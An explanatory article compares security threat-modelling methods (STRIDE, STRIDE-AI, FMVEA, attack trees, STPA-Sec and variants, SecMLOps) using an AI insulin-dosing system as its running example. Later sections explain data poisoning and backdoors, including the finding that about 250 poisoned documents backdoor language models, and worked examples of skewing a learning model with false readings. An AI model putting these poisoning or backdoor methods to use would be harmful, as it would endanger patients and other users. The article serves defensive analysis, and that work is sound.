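| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes 100 to 180 |
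| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | Nobody can show which device sent the 180 |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A stranger reads the patient's glucose |
| Denial of service | Availability | No reading arrives |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone with permission only to view readings becomes able to change them |

Analysts usually apply the list to a data-flow diagram, which shows where data enters a system, which programs process it, where they store it and where it goes next. They also draw trust boundaries, the lines that data crosses when it passes between parts under different control. In the insulin system, one boundary lies between the meter and the phone, because different companies make them, and another lies between the phone and the cloud server. The diagram shows a glucose reading and an insulin dose alike as data in transit, whereas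 a control structure would label the reading as feedback and the dose as a command.

In the most common version, analysts follow a standard chart of which threats apply to which kind of element. An outside person or system gets two, spoofing and repudiation. A data flow gets three: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A process, meaning a running program, gets all six. A simple diagram of the insulin system with two people, four programs and six data flows would therefore produce

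2 × 2 + 4 × 6 + 6 × 3 = 46

threats to consider, before anyone adds a database or a second model of meter. Beyer lists this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its dependence on a good diagram and its lack of any built-in ranking.

The STRIDE entry lists the altered reading only as tampering with the data flow from meter to phone. That is enough for a designer to know which link to protect, but the entry does not include the 1.2 units or the fall to 40. It would be the same if the link carried step counts.

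Beyer also objects that the six categories leave out who the attacker is and whether that person had permission to act. This objection clearly applies to an app that accepts typed readings, because a relative who is allowed to use the patient's phone could type in 180 and pass every permission check. Beyer's ratings of the existing methods need some caution, however. Beyer works for a security consultancy and is proposing a new method that builds on STRIDE and attack trees, and the comparison gives that method full marks on every rated dimension.

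### Two frameworks called STRIDE-AI

Two different frameworks, from 2022 and 2026, adapt STRIDE to machine-learning systems, and both are called STRIDE-AI. The later paper does not cite the earlier one.

The 2022 framework covers machine learning in general. An analyst lists the assets a team creates while building and running a model, such as labelled data, the trained model and its predictions. For each asset, the analyst asks how it could fail, decides which security property that failure would violate, and looks up the matching STRIDE threat. The framework redefines the properties to suit models. Availability normally means that a service responds when needed, but the framework also requires the output to serve the model's intended purpose. By that definition, a dosing model that promptly returns wrong doses has lost availability.

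Its worked example is a solar energy company that sends sensor data to a model that predicts equipment failures. Devices at the power stations sign the data, so the analyst can rule out sensor readings forged elsewhere. But the company adds the training labels later, and the signature does not cover them, so an attacker could still change them. The insulin system has a similar gap, because a signature from the meter would not expose a reading that was already false when the meter signed it.

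Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, are mainly concerned with generative AI such as chatbots. Their analyst maps the flow of data and marks "probabilistic trust boundaries", a name that reflects how unpredictable AI output can be. At each boundary the analyst applies an adapted list of threats, then builds attack trees and chooses safeguards by risk score. The six letters take on new meanings:

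- Spoofing becomes impersonation of a trusted model.
- Tampering becomes poisoning of the training data or the model.
- Repudiation becomes the loss of records that would trace an output to its source.
- Information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data by querying the model.
- Denial of service becomes the exhaustion of computing resources.
- Elevation of privilege becomes the bypassing of a model's safety rules.

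The researchers tried the framework on one chatbot in a test environment, sending it 50 hostile prompts three times each. At first 80% of the attacks succeeded, and 15% did after the researchers added two safeguards. This is good evidence that the safeguards helped that chatbot, but much weaker evidence for the new list of threats, because nobody checked whether an analyst using ordinary STRIDE would have found the same problem.

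For the insulin system, the new list would work less well than the original. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz define tampering as a change that permanently alters the model's behaviour. A false glucose reading doesn't change the model, so it isn't tampering under this definition, and it fits none of the other five categories. The framework covers one kind of false data at inference time, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email that a chatbot reads, but it classifies this as bypassing safety rules, and a dosing model that receives a number has no such rules. An analyst would do better to keep the original meaning of tampering for data in use and add the 2022 framework's questions for the data and files behind the model.

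### Failure modes, with and without an attacker

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began in the military and spread to aerospace, car making and other industries. To carry one out, an engineer lists what each part is supposed to do, how it could fail and what might cause that failure. The engineer then works out the effect on neighbouring parts, the whole system and finally the user.

FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis) also covers deliberate attacks. Yu (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, describes each FMVEA record as a chain of a vulnerability, a threat agent (the attacker), a threat mode (the kind of attack), a threat effect and the probability of an attack. Analysts can use STRIDE to suggest the threat modes. They would record the altered reading under the two methods as follows.

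| | FMEA | FMVEA |
|---|---|---|
| Part and function | The wireless link delivers the reading the meter sent | Same |
| What goes wrong | It delivers 180 instead of 100 | Tampering |
| Cause | Interference or a software fault | The link accepts altered readings, and an attacker is within radio range |
| Effect on the next part | The phone stores 180 | Same |
| Effect on the system | The model recommends 1.2 units | Same |
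| Effect on the user | Glucose falls to about 40 | Same |
| Likelihood | How often the link corrupts a reading | How probable an attack is |

The difference in causes affects which safeguards look adequate. Many communication links attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message that lets the receiver detect accidental corruption. An engineer doing an FMEA could reasonably treat corrupted readings as well controlled, because interference would almost never change a reading and also produce a matching checksum. But an attacker who can rewrite the reading can usually recalculate an ordinary checksum too. FMVEA should expose this problem because the analyst has to name an attacker and a vulnerability.

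### Attack trees and combinations of weaknesses

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and divides it into smaller steps. The attacker needs only one of the steps below an OR branch, but all of the steps below an AND branch. Analysts sometimes add costs or probabilities to the branches. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the technique.

Suppose the insulin app rejects glucose readings that do not fit the patient's recent history. A tree for a false high reading could look like this:

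- **Goal: the app accepts a false high reading (AND)**
  - Change the reading (OR)
    - A: inside the meter
    - On the wireless link (AND)
      - B: get within radio range
      - C: exploit a flaw in the link
    - D: on the phone
  - E: learn the patient's recent insulin doses, in order to choose a believable value

With ∧ for AND and ∨ for OR, the tree is

goal = (A ∨ (B ∧ C) ∨ D) ∧ E

Multiplying this out gives three complete routes: A and E; B, C and E; or D and E. Repairing the wireless link removes only the second, while keeping the dose history secret removes all three, so read-only access to a patient's phone matters more than it seems to. Elnawawy and colleagues note that read access to the pump's commands would help an attacker in the same way.

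The result depends heavily on the assumption about the app. If the app accepts any number, the attacker does not need E, and protecting the dose history blocks none of the routes. An attacker might also guess a believable value.

Beyer describes attack trees as a tool for analysing threats in depth rather than discovering them, because the analyst must already know the attacker's goal. STPA-Sec can supply that goal. For example, the unsafe control action "a dose when true glucose is at or below target and no meal is due" could be the root of a tree, with the altered reading several levels below. But attack trees take more time and computation as systems grow more complex, as Grofsky (2025) notes in a study of automated threat modelling.

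### Does the method or the diagram miss the peripherals?

Elnawawy and colleagues argue that STRIDE and FMEA are inadequate for connected medical devices. They say STRIDE does not account for attackers who exploit peripheral devices, and that it classes every way of altering glucose data as tampering without showing how the alteration happens. They accept that engineers could use FMEA to assess a meter or a phone, but say it does not show how a weakness there would spread through the system and affect the model's predictions.

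An analyst using STRIDE can miss a threat because the system diagram is incomplete. For example, a manufacturer might draw only its own app and cloud model, with glucose data arriving from an unspecified source. The diagram has no link between meter and phone, so the analyst records no threat there. If the diagram also includes the meter, the wireless link, the phone's operating system and the pump, the analyst immediately finds the tampering threat with the same checklist.

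Elnawawy and colleagues describe this problem in a real product, IDx-DR, which is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its developers assessed the software for several security risks but not the compatible camera, which came with a computer running Windows 7. An attacker might exploit known vulnerabilities in Windows 7 to install malware that alters the images before IDx-DR receives them. An analyst using STPA-Sec would also have missed this threat if the analysis had excluded the camera.

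STRIDE's conventions make the omission easier. A manufacturer may well draw the meter as an outside system because another company makes it. Under the standard chart, only spoofing and repudiation then apply to the meter, so the analyst never considers tampering inside it. If the analyst draws the meter as a process, all six threats apply.

The criticism of FMEA is weaker than it first appears, because the form has room for effects on the next part, the whole system and the user. The table above, for example, follows the altered reading to the patient. But different companies hold the knowledge needed to fill in those rows. Engineers at the meter company may not know that an app will use their readings to set insulin doses, and the app's developers cannot know which meter each patient will buy. The developers could still include one generic meter in their diagram and assume that it may send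 false values. The analysis would then cover the danger without anyone having to predict the particular flaw.

The complaint about combinations of weaknesses is more justified. In a STRIDE list or an FMEA table, reading the patient's doses and altering the patient's glucose values are separate entries, and nothing prompts the analyst to combine them. An attack tree could solve this problem, but a better diagram would not.

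### What STPA-Sec overlooks

Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016), in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, found that STPA-Sec offers little guidance on intentionally caused scenarios, leaves out data exchanges that are not directly connected to control, and handles confidentiality poorly. They proposed adding prompts to the search for causes, such as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of a feedback path.

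The insulin example shows the problem with confidentiality. The losses chosen earlier were injury to the patient and loss of comfort or independence. If a thief copies years of glucose readings from a backup server, no dose changes, so an analyst who works back from those losses will never find the theft. Adding a third loss, exposure of the patient's private information, gives the analyst a reason to look for it. But if the backup server plays no part in dosing, it may still be missing from the control structure.

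An experiment with an autonomous boat suggests that listing the loss is not always enough. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, studied Revolt, a three-metre model of a concept ship. They had already analysed it with STPA and STPA-Sec, and their list of losses included loss of information. They then combined STPA-Sec with each of five other techniques and counted the additional threats each combination found.

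| Technique added to STPA-Sec | Additional threats |
|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases (descriptions of how someone could abuse a system's functions) | 2 |
| Attack tree | 1 |
| Business process diagram | 1 |
| STS-ml, a diagram of social and technical interactions | 0 |

Most of the five threats found with the data-flow diagram involved missing encryption between components. The researchers found one more way to tamper with the boat's Wi-Fi using the attack tree. They used the business process diagram to identify the threat that a malicious operator could install a keylogger and steal information about the boat's movements and cargo.

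For that comparison, Torkildson and colleagues converted the control structure directly into a data-flow diagram. They later drew a fuller diagram that wasn't limited to data involved in control, and completed the security analysis before looking for unsafe control actions. The new diagram included links that the first lacked, such as 4G, and the researchers used it to identify more communications that needed protection, including those between the video cameras and the controllers. They recommend using a data-flow diagram before STPA and again when looking for causes.

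The boat study supports the criticism that STPA-Sec misses some data flows, but it is weak evidence about the best order of work. The same team had already analysed the boat, so a second look might have found more with any method. It also changed the diagram and the order of work together, and either could explain the improvement. With counts as low as five and two, a different boat could easily produce a different ranking.

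### STPA-DFSec, a version built on data flows

Yu objects that a data-flow diagram converted from a control structure will have the same gaps as the structure. Yu's alternative, STPA-DFSec, keeps the four stages of STPA but follows data from the start.

1. The analyst chooses losses from a general list: harm to life, physical property, non-physical property (such as private information) or the environment. Confidentiality, integrity and availability then serve as prompts for finding vulnerabilities that could lead to those losses.
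2. A functional interaction structure replaces the control structure. The analyst divides each component into small functions, such as receiving, checking, encrypting and transmitting data, and draws the flows between them.
3. For each function, the analyst considers what happens if it does not run, if it runs under bad conditions, or if it takes too long. The harmful cases are "insecure function behaviours".
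4. The analyst looks for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other software calls it, the available computing resources and the communication links.

In the insulin system, one of these functions is the phone's check on each incoming glucose reading.

| Prompt | Insecure behaviour | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not executed | The phone skips the check but reports that the reading passed | Malicious software bypasses the function |
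| Executed under bad conditions | The phone accepts 180 as genuine | Someone altered the reading on the link |
| Too slow | The check finishes after the reading is out of date | Another program occupies the phone's processor |

A software engineer could act on each row because it identifies the function that needs work, but the rows contain nothing about insulin. Yu acknowledges that STPA-DFSec ignores what data means to the application, and an analyst who used it alone could not tell a harmful false reading from a harmless one. STPA-Sec provides that distinction because each unsafe control action specifies when a dose would hurt the patient.

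Yu compared STPA-DFSec and STPA-Sec on a digital car key, a phone that unlocks a car over Bluetooth with the help of a cloud server. In the published worked examples, STPA-DFSec produced four insecure behaviours and six loss scenarios for one function, encrypting data with the server's public key. STPA-Sec produced two insecure actions and seven loss scenarios for one control action, registering the phone with the server.

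These numbers are no basis for judging which method finds more, because registering a phone involves several functions and encryption is only one of them. Comparing the scenarios themselves is more informative. The STPA-Sec scenario in which someone maliciously modifies the phone's software matched three STPA-DFSec scenarios: the software skips encryption, uses a forged key or runs a corrupted algorithm. Conversely, a single STPA-DFSec scenario could match several from STPA-Sec, because one fault in a shared function could affect registering, logging in and locking the door.

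In the car-key study, Yu found a confidentiality problem using STPA-Sec, although Yu argues that the method neglects eavesdropping and the security of the channels that carry commands. The problem was a registration that succeeds but leaks the user's account name and password, and one of the causes was an eavesdropper on the channel. Yu probably found the leak with STPA-Sec because the STPA-Sec and STPA-DFSec analyses shared a list of vulnerabilities that included leaked information. Some of the benefit of STPA-DFSec may therefore come from the prompts in its first stage, which an STPA-Sec analyst could also use.

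Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) made a stronger claim in an earlier version of the work, *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*. They reported that STPA-DFSec covered every STPA-Sec scenario for the car key and found others, such as an attacker who ties up computing resources until a function misses its deadline. The 2021 paper presents the method as a complement to STPA-Sec, not a substitute. That conclusion is safer because the same people carried out both analyses, which Yu and colleagues acknowledged might have influenced the outcome. They planned experiments with different groups of analysts.

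*An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) also applies the data-flow approach to the systems that diagnose faults and update software inside cars. It lists 17 insecure behaviours and 23 loss scenarios, most of them general enough to reuse on other devices. In one, someone bypasses a data check but it still returns an "OK", which could equally happen on the insulin patient's phone.

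### Comparisons with CHASSIS

CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) is another method for studying accidents and attacks together. Analysts write misuse cases and draw sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between people and components. For the altered reading, they would describe someone interfering with the meter's message, then draw the false value passing to the phone, the model and the pump.

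Wei and Madnick (2018) applied CHASSIS and STPA-Sec to wireless software updates for cars. According to the car-key paper by Yu and colleagues, STPA-Sec identified more hazards, while CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. Their paper on in-vehicle systems adds that STPA-Sec was stronger on social and organisational factors, and that CHASSIS focused more on what misusers and attackers might do.

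Schmittner and co-workers compared CHASSIS with FMVEA in a case study of automotive systems. Yu and colleagues report that CHASSIS suited early, high-level design but relied heavily on expert knowledge, while FMVEA worked better later, when the analysts had a detailed model of the system. Yu's 2021 paper recommends CHASSIS for the technical development phase rather than early design, but it compares CHASSIS with STPA-Sec, which needs even less documentation. Together, the two comparisons place STPA-Sec earliest in development, followed by CHASSIS and then FMVEA.

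Counts of hazards or scenarios are a poor way to rank these methods, because a method can produce a longer list just by dividing the same problem more finely. In the car-key study, for example, malicious changes to the phone's software counted as one scenario under STPA-Sec and three under STPA-DFSec. Better evidence would come from having separate teams each apply one method to a system with known flaws, then counting the flaws each team finds. Neither the boat study nor the car-key study did this.

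### Choosing a method

The choice of method should depend first on the type of system. If software doses a patient or steers a vehicle, STPA-Sec is a good starting point, because the analyst has to work out when each command would cause harm. STRIDE or STPA-DFSec fits better for an app that only stores glucose readings for a doctor, because the app has few commands to analyse and the main concern is theft or alteration of the records. For a product that combines control with sensitive data, Yun's *A Structured STPA-STRIDE Based Security Threat Modeling Framework* uses control structures and the STRIDE categories together, with a car's door controls as the example. Yun proposes this combination partly because STPA-Sec fits poorly with existing security practice.

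The stage of development also limits which methods engineers can use. Before they have chosen the parts, they can list losses and unsafe commands. STRIDE becomes useful once they can draw the main data flows. STPA-DFSec requires knowledge of how each component processes data. FMVEA is most practical when the parts are fixed and separate teams are responsible for them, because each team can fill in its own section. Someone then has to check the connections between the sections, or the analysis will miss weaknesses that matter only in combination.

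Many companies also lack the people to do all this. Grofsky cites a survey in which only 10% of IT leaders felt confident that their threat modelling covered most of their applications, and blames complexity, cost and a shortage of specialists. STRIDE is easy to adopt and works well for familiar parts such as a Bluetooth link, where analysts have long experience of attacks. That experience helps less with a new kind of device, so a team building one has more reason to put the work into STPA-Sec.

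A small company building the insulin app could combine the less demanding parts of several methods. It could begin by listing the harmful doses with a clinician, which takes little security expertise. Its engineers would then draw a data-flow diagram that includes a generic meter, the phone's operating system and the pump, and apply STRIDE first to the flows that can change a dose. They would build attack trees for the tampering threats that could cause an overdose, to look for combinations of weaknesses. They would also need to check the rest of the diagram separately for privacy threats, because data that never affects a dose can still be worth stealing.

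## Extending the analysis to training data, model files and updates

The diagrams so far show the insulin system in use, with readings travelling up to the model and doses coming down. Suppose the meter is accurate, nobody has tampered with the phone, and the pump delivers exactly what the model recommends. The patient can still receive a dangerous dose if someone corrupted the model while the company was building it. An analyst who has only the operating diagram can write "the model recommends too much insulin" but cannot trace the cause any further back.

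Papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components rarely model how those systems are developed. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 such papers, selected from 144 search results, and found only two that modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. Most of the 31 concerned vehicles, ships or robots. Five considered security, and the single health-care paper dealt with privacy.

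Qi and colleagues identify two gaps in this work. First, the studies concentrate on operation. They argue that when conventional software fails in use, engineers can normally find the cause from the failure itself, but the cause of a learned model's failure may lie in its data, training or design. Second, every study treated the model as a single component, so no analyst could trace a cause to a particular part of it.

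### From data collection to retraining

An analyst closes the first gap by adding the company that builds the model, and its suppliers, to the control structure. The table covers the stages for the insulin system.

| Stage | What someone could corrupt | Who has access | Evidence this might leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Glucose readings, meal entries, dose records | Patients, clinics, meter makers, data suppliers | Records differ from the source's own copy |
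| Labelling | The "right answer" attached to each record | Annotators, or whoever controls the sensor | A second, independent labeller disagrees |
| Training | Code, settings, a pretrained model from outside | Engineers, cloud provider, authors of software libraries | A repeat run gives a noticeably different model |
| Evaluation | Test data, pass mark, reported results | Engineers, suppliers of test data | Another team cannot reproduce the results |
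| Packaging | The parameter file, or settings such as units | Engineers who build the release | The file differs from the one the team evaluated |
| Deployment | The file in transit, or the choice of version | Update service, cloud operator | A device reports a version nobody approved |
| Retraining | New readings from devices in use | Patients, and anyone who can alter their readings | Doses shift on a fixed set of test cases |

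Labelling deserves more attention than its row suggests. In an image system, people usually label the images, so an attacker who alters the images does not automatically control the labels. For a model that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, the label is the reading that the same sensor sends half an hour later. Someone who can falsify the sensor's readings therefore controls both the inputs and the labels, and there is no independent set of labels to check them against.

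The company's decisions are control actions too, and the analyst can put them through the same questions as a dose command:

- **U-9:** The company releases a model that recommends too large a dose at some true glucose levels [H-1].
- **U-10:** The update service installs a model that the company has not found safe for these patients [H-1, H-2].
- **U-11:** The company does not withdraw a model after it starts recommending harmful doses [H-1, H-2].

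The company also has a process model, which includes the belief that its test data are uncorrupted. If one supplier provided both the training data and the test data, the same corruption may be in both, and a poisoned model could score well on the test because it reproduces the false answers. This is a causal scenario for U-9 that involves no break-in.

### What poisoning looks like from the outside

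Vassilev and colleagues classify data poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. The crudest attacks make the whole model less accurate, so developers can usually detect them. Targeted attacks change the model's output for a few chosen cases or one group of people, and are known to be hard to defend against.

An average error can easily hide targeted poisoning. Suppose a model's glucose predictions are off by 20 mg/dL on average, and poisoning adds 80 mg/dL to the error for 2% of patients. The average error rises by 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 mg/dL, to 21.6 mg/dL. A reviewer might attribute that rise to chance, but an extra 80 mg/dL could be enough to cause a severe overdose. Reporting errors separately for each group of patients would help if the company's groups include the one the attacker targeted.

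A backdoor is a hidden rule that the model learns from poisoned examples. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then it gives the output the attacker wants. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. In the insulin system, a trigger might be an unusual pattern of readings. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker needs to control data both during training and in use. This connects the two halves of the diagram, because protecting the wireless link may also stop an attacker from delivering the trigger, even if the backdoor is already in the model.

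Finding the backdoor itself is harder. Most of the defences that Vassilev and colleagues review were built for image classifiers and assume a fixed trigger. A more general technique requires the defender to train thousands of extra models for comparison. A small company with a glucose model should probably not count on finding a backdoor by inspection.

To guard against an altered model file, the company can digitally sign the file it evaluated, and the device can refuse any file that does not match the signature. A valid signature is strong evidence that the file was not altered after evaluation, but a model trained on poisoned data will have one too. The check will also pass if an attacker makes the device reinstall an old version with a known fault, so the device has to check which version it is installing.

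### How much poisoned data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models needed no more than 250 even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control some fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

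For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed shares such as 0.1%, which for that model would mean roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly.

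The figure of 250 comes from a simple backdoor in language models, so it can't be assumed to hold for a dosing model that reads glucose values. The more useful lesson is that collecting more clean data may not weaken a backdoor.

Making a model less accurate overall can take far more poisoned data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, poisoned the training data for a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. They moved the labels for about one in ten pedestrians to the wrong place in the images, often onto objects such as trees or streetlights. The detector's miss rate, averaged over several settings for false alarms, rose from 9.9% to 21.7%. An ordinary accuracy test on clean images would reveal damage on that scale.

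The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that analysts should consider the number of records an attacker could reach as well as the percentage. For example, if a company has a million records and accepts no more than 1% of them from any one clinic, a single clinic can still supply 10,000.

### When a device learns from false readings

If a company collects its training data from devices in use, attackers can inject false data without access to the company itself. Vassilev and colleagues list three incidents of this kind, all involving systems that kept learning after release. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in less than a day, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted doctored samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify a family of ransomware.

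The insulin system could have the same weakness. Suppose the app learns each patient's sensitivity, meaning how far one unit of insulin lowers their glucose, from past doses:

sensitivity = (reading before − reading after) ÷ dose

The patient in the earlier scenarios has a true sensitivity of 50 and a target of 120. When their true glucose is 180, 1.2 units of insulin lowers it to the target. An attacker changes only the later reading, from 120 to 150. The app then records that 1.2 units lowered glucose by only 30, a sensitivity of 25, which implies that the patient needs more insulin. The next table shows what happens the next time the patient is at 180, after the attacker has gone and every reading is true. It assumes that the app averages all its records.

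| Share of false records | Learned sensitivity | Dose at a true 180 | Resulting glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 1.2 units | 120 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 1.6 units | 100 |
| 75% | 31.25 | 1.92 units | 84 |
| 100% | 25 | 2.4 units | 60 |

The false readings have stopped, but the model, which was accurate during the attack, is now wrong. Repairing the wireless link therefore no longer protects the patient. Accurate records would eventually correct the sensitivity estimate, since a fall of 120 after 2.4 units again gives 50, but by then the patient's glucose has already dropped to 60.

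In this example, the share of false records matters because the app takes an average. If a model learns from only one patient, an attacker on that patient's wireless link could falsify nearly all of its training data. The same attacker would barely move the average if the company trained one model on 10,000 patients.

Some companies use federated learning, in which each device trains its own copy of the model and sends back only the changes, so that readings aren't collected centrally. A compromised device can then send harmful changes directly. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the devices to degrade the shared model this way, and most backdoors fade if the compromised devices stop taking part.

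Monitoring can make the problem worse when it triggers retraining. Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining when incoming data drift from the training data, and they warn that attackers could shift the data slowly and deliberately. An attacker who falsifies readings might therefore both trigger the retraining and supply the data for it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar danger in factories and power plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor data. An attacker who imitates corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to miss a real attack later.

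The analysis should lead to constraints on updates, whatever regulators require. The company needs to know which readings went into which version of the model, or it cannot remove the false ones after discovering an attack. It also needs to be able to go back to an earlier version. It should compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, because a rule that lets each update raise doses by up to 5% would allow them to double in 15 updates.

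### DeepSTPA and the emergency brake

Qi and colleagues designed DeepSTPA to close both of the gaps they had found. It keeps the usual steps of STPA but adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. The control structure also shows the model's layers, the successive stages through which a neural network processes an input.

Qi and colleagues' published example is an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Its network estimates the value of each possible action, and the system normally picks the action with the highest estimate. The losses considered are damage to the car, damage to its surroundings and injury to people. They list five unsafe control actions.

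| Where it occurs | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Preparing the simulation | The developer designs an incomplete reward function |
| Training | The developer chooses a wrong training setting |
| Operation | The braking component does not give the correct signal |
| Inside the model | A layer scans the image too coarsely and extracts too little information |
| Inside the model | The network's estimate of the best action's value differs from the true value |

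Ordinary STPA would easily find the third from the operating diagram, but not the first two, so the extra loops are useful. For example, a developer might reward the brake for avoiding collisions but forget a secondary goal. The car would behave badly, and nobody could tell why by watching it drive. None of the five examples involves an attacker, but the extra loops show where one could act, for instance by altering the reward function or the simulated scenarios.

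The layer-level entries are less convincing. Developers choose how coarsely a layer scans an image, so this would fit better as a cause of the third entry than as a separate command. Neither entry includes the situation in which the car would be in danger. For the last entry, Qi and colleagues recommend more varied training data, a better balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, reuse of past experience, and more frequent rewards. A competent engineer would probably consider all of these without a hazard analysis.

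Qi and colleagues say that DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively" and that STPA does so "partially". They rate DeepSTPA high on cost and difficulty and STPA low on both. In these ratings they are judging their own method, and they give no count of the real faults that either method found.

For security, a simpler reason to look inside the model is that its layers can come from different sources. Companies often take a pretrained network and retrain only its last few layers on their own data. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors designed to survive this retraining. An analyst could therefore divide the model into the layers the company inherited and the layers it trained itself, and ask who supplied the inherited ones. This adds one line to the diagram and doesn't require detail about how each layer works.

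### A pedestrian detector analysed from data to deployment

SecMLOps, the framework that Zhang and colleagues tested on pedestrian detection, assigns security tasks to eight roles throughout a model's life. It uses STRIDE for threat modelling, with a data-flow diagram that begins with two sources outside the company, one supplying the detector with street images and the other with pretrained models. The team rated spoofing and tampering as highly likely for the images and moderately likely for the pretrained models.

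The second source may matter more than its rating implies. To avoid marking every image by hand, the developers use a pretrained model to generate some of the labels from which the detector learns to tell roads, cars and people apart. Whoever supplies that model is in effect one of the labellers. The analyst could easily have overlooked this by drawing the model as just another software component.

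Zhang and colleagues propose controls for the pipeline. Each model must have a signed record of its data, settings and training equipment, and two people in different roles must approve any update. The company keeps a set of examples it has verified as clean, equal to at least 10% of the training data, to compare with new data. If it suspects an attack, it returns to the last verified version.

The experiments tested something narrower, a combination of four techniques that make training more robust.

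| | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| About 10% of labels poisoned | 21.7% | 12.8% |

The techniques worked against this attack, but the system missed a few more pedestrians when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test the signed records, the approvals or a compromised pretrained model, so their results provide little evidence about whether the wider framework would catch a careful attacker.

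One of the framework's release rules also shows why a pipeline analysis still needs to identify hazards. The rule requires a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance when testers attack its inputs. Poisoned labels cut the share of pedestrians that the undefended detector found from 90.1% to 78.3%. If that share is the measure of performance, the detector kept 87% of it and would meet the 80% standard, even though its miss rate more than doubled. An analyst using STPA would instead start from how many missed pedestrians are tolerable, and in what situations.

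Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small team may find eight roles overwhelming and have to combine them. In a company of five, the engineer who collects the insulin data could easily also approve the model, so the second signature would add very little.

### Using lists of known attacks

Two public catalogues can help an analyst check the stages for omissions. The latest edition of the first, by Vassilev and colleagues, is from March 2025. It gives each type of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning, and lists six capabilities an attacker of a predictive model might have. The capabilities are probably more useful here than the attack names, because the analyst can go through the pipeline and ask who has each one. For example, "source code control" covers changes to outside software libraries and to the random numbers used in training. An analyst who checked only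 data and model files would miss one published attack that manipulates this randomness to make a model less accurate on chosen classes.

The second catalogue is ATLAS, run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at each point) and technique (how), and adds case studies. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, published research or a documented incident supports every technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies that September, and introduced a label for the strength of the evidence, such as "feasible" for a technique that has worked in a research setting. This could help a company decide what to examine first, but it would be a mistake to drop every technique that has only worked in a laboratory, because attackers have had few learned insulin systems to try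 them on.

Both lists are incomplete. Vassilev and colleagues say that theirs is not exhaustive, and they leave ordinary cyberattacks on the surrounding computers to other taxonomies. An attack that uses a stolen password to replace a model file might therefore fall outside their list. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a phase of work ending that April added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, which now has monthly releases. Much of the growth concerns language models and AI agents, so little of it may apply to glucose software.

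No general list can include all the facts that make an attack dangerous in a particular product. An analyst would not learn from either catalogue that a glucose model takes its labels from its own sensor, or that a false reading after a dose does more lasting damage than one before it. The analyst has to get these facts from the control structure and from people who understand diabetes, and can then use the catalogues to look for ways an attacker might exploit them.

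It may also matter who does the checking. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on learned models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. A sample of 12 is weak evidence at most, and the result for work experience in machine learning only narrowly missed significance. Still, the engineers who run a training pipeline are often the only people who know where its data come from, so a company would be unwise to leave the checklist to either group alone.

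A completed checklist also goes out of date. The March 2025 taxonomy already included backdoor poisoning, but a company training a large language model could have reasonably dismissed it that summer on the grounds that nobody could slip in enough poisoned text. The results Souly and colleagues published in October undermined that reasoning.

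## Testing whether false inputs change the decision

In the false feedback scenario, changing a reading from 100 to 180 led to 1.2 units of unneeded insulin. A simple rule calculated that dose from a single reading. A learned model may also use earlier readings, meals and past doses, so one false value might barely change its output, or might change it more than it would change the rule's. Engineers have to feed false data to the model to find out.

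### Choices that shape the result

Engineers first decide what the simulated attacker can read and alter. An attacker with access to the insulin system's wireless link could alter glucose readings, but not a meal that the patient types into the phone. If the test lets the attacker alter everything, almost any model will fail.

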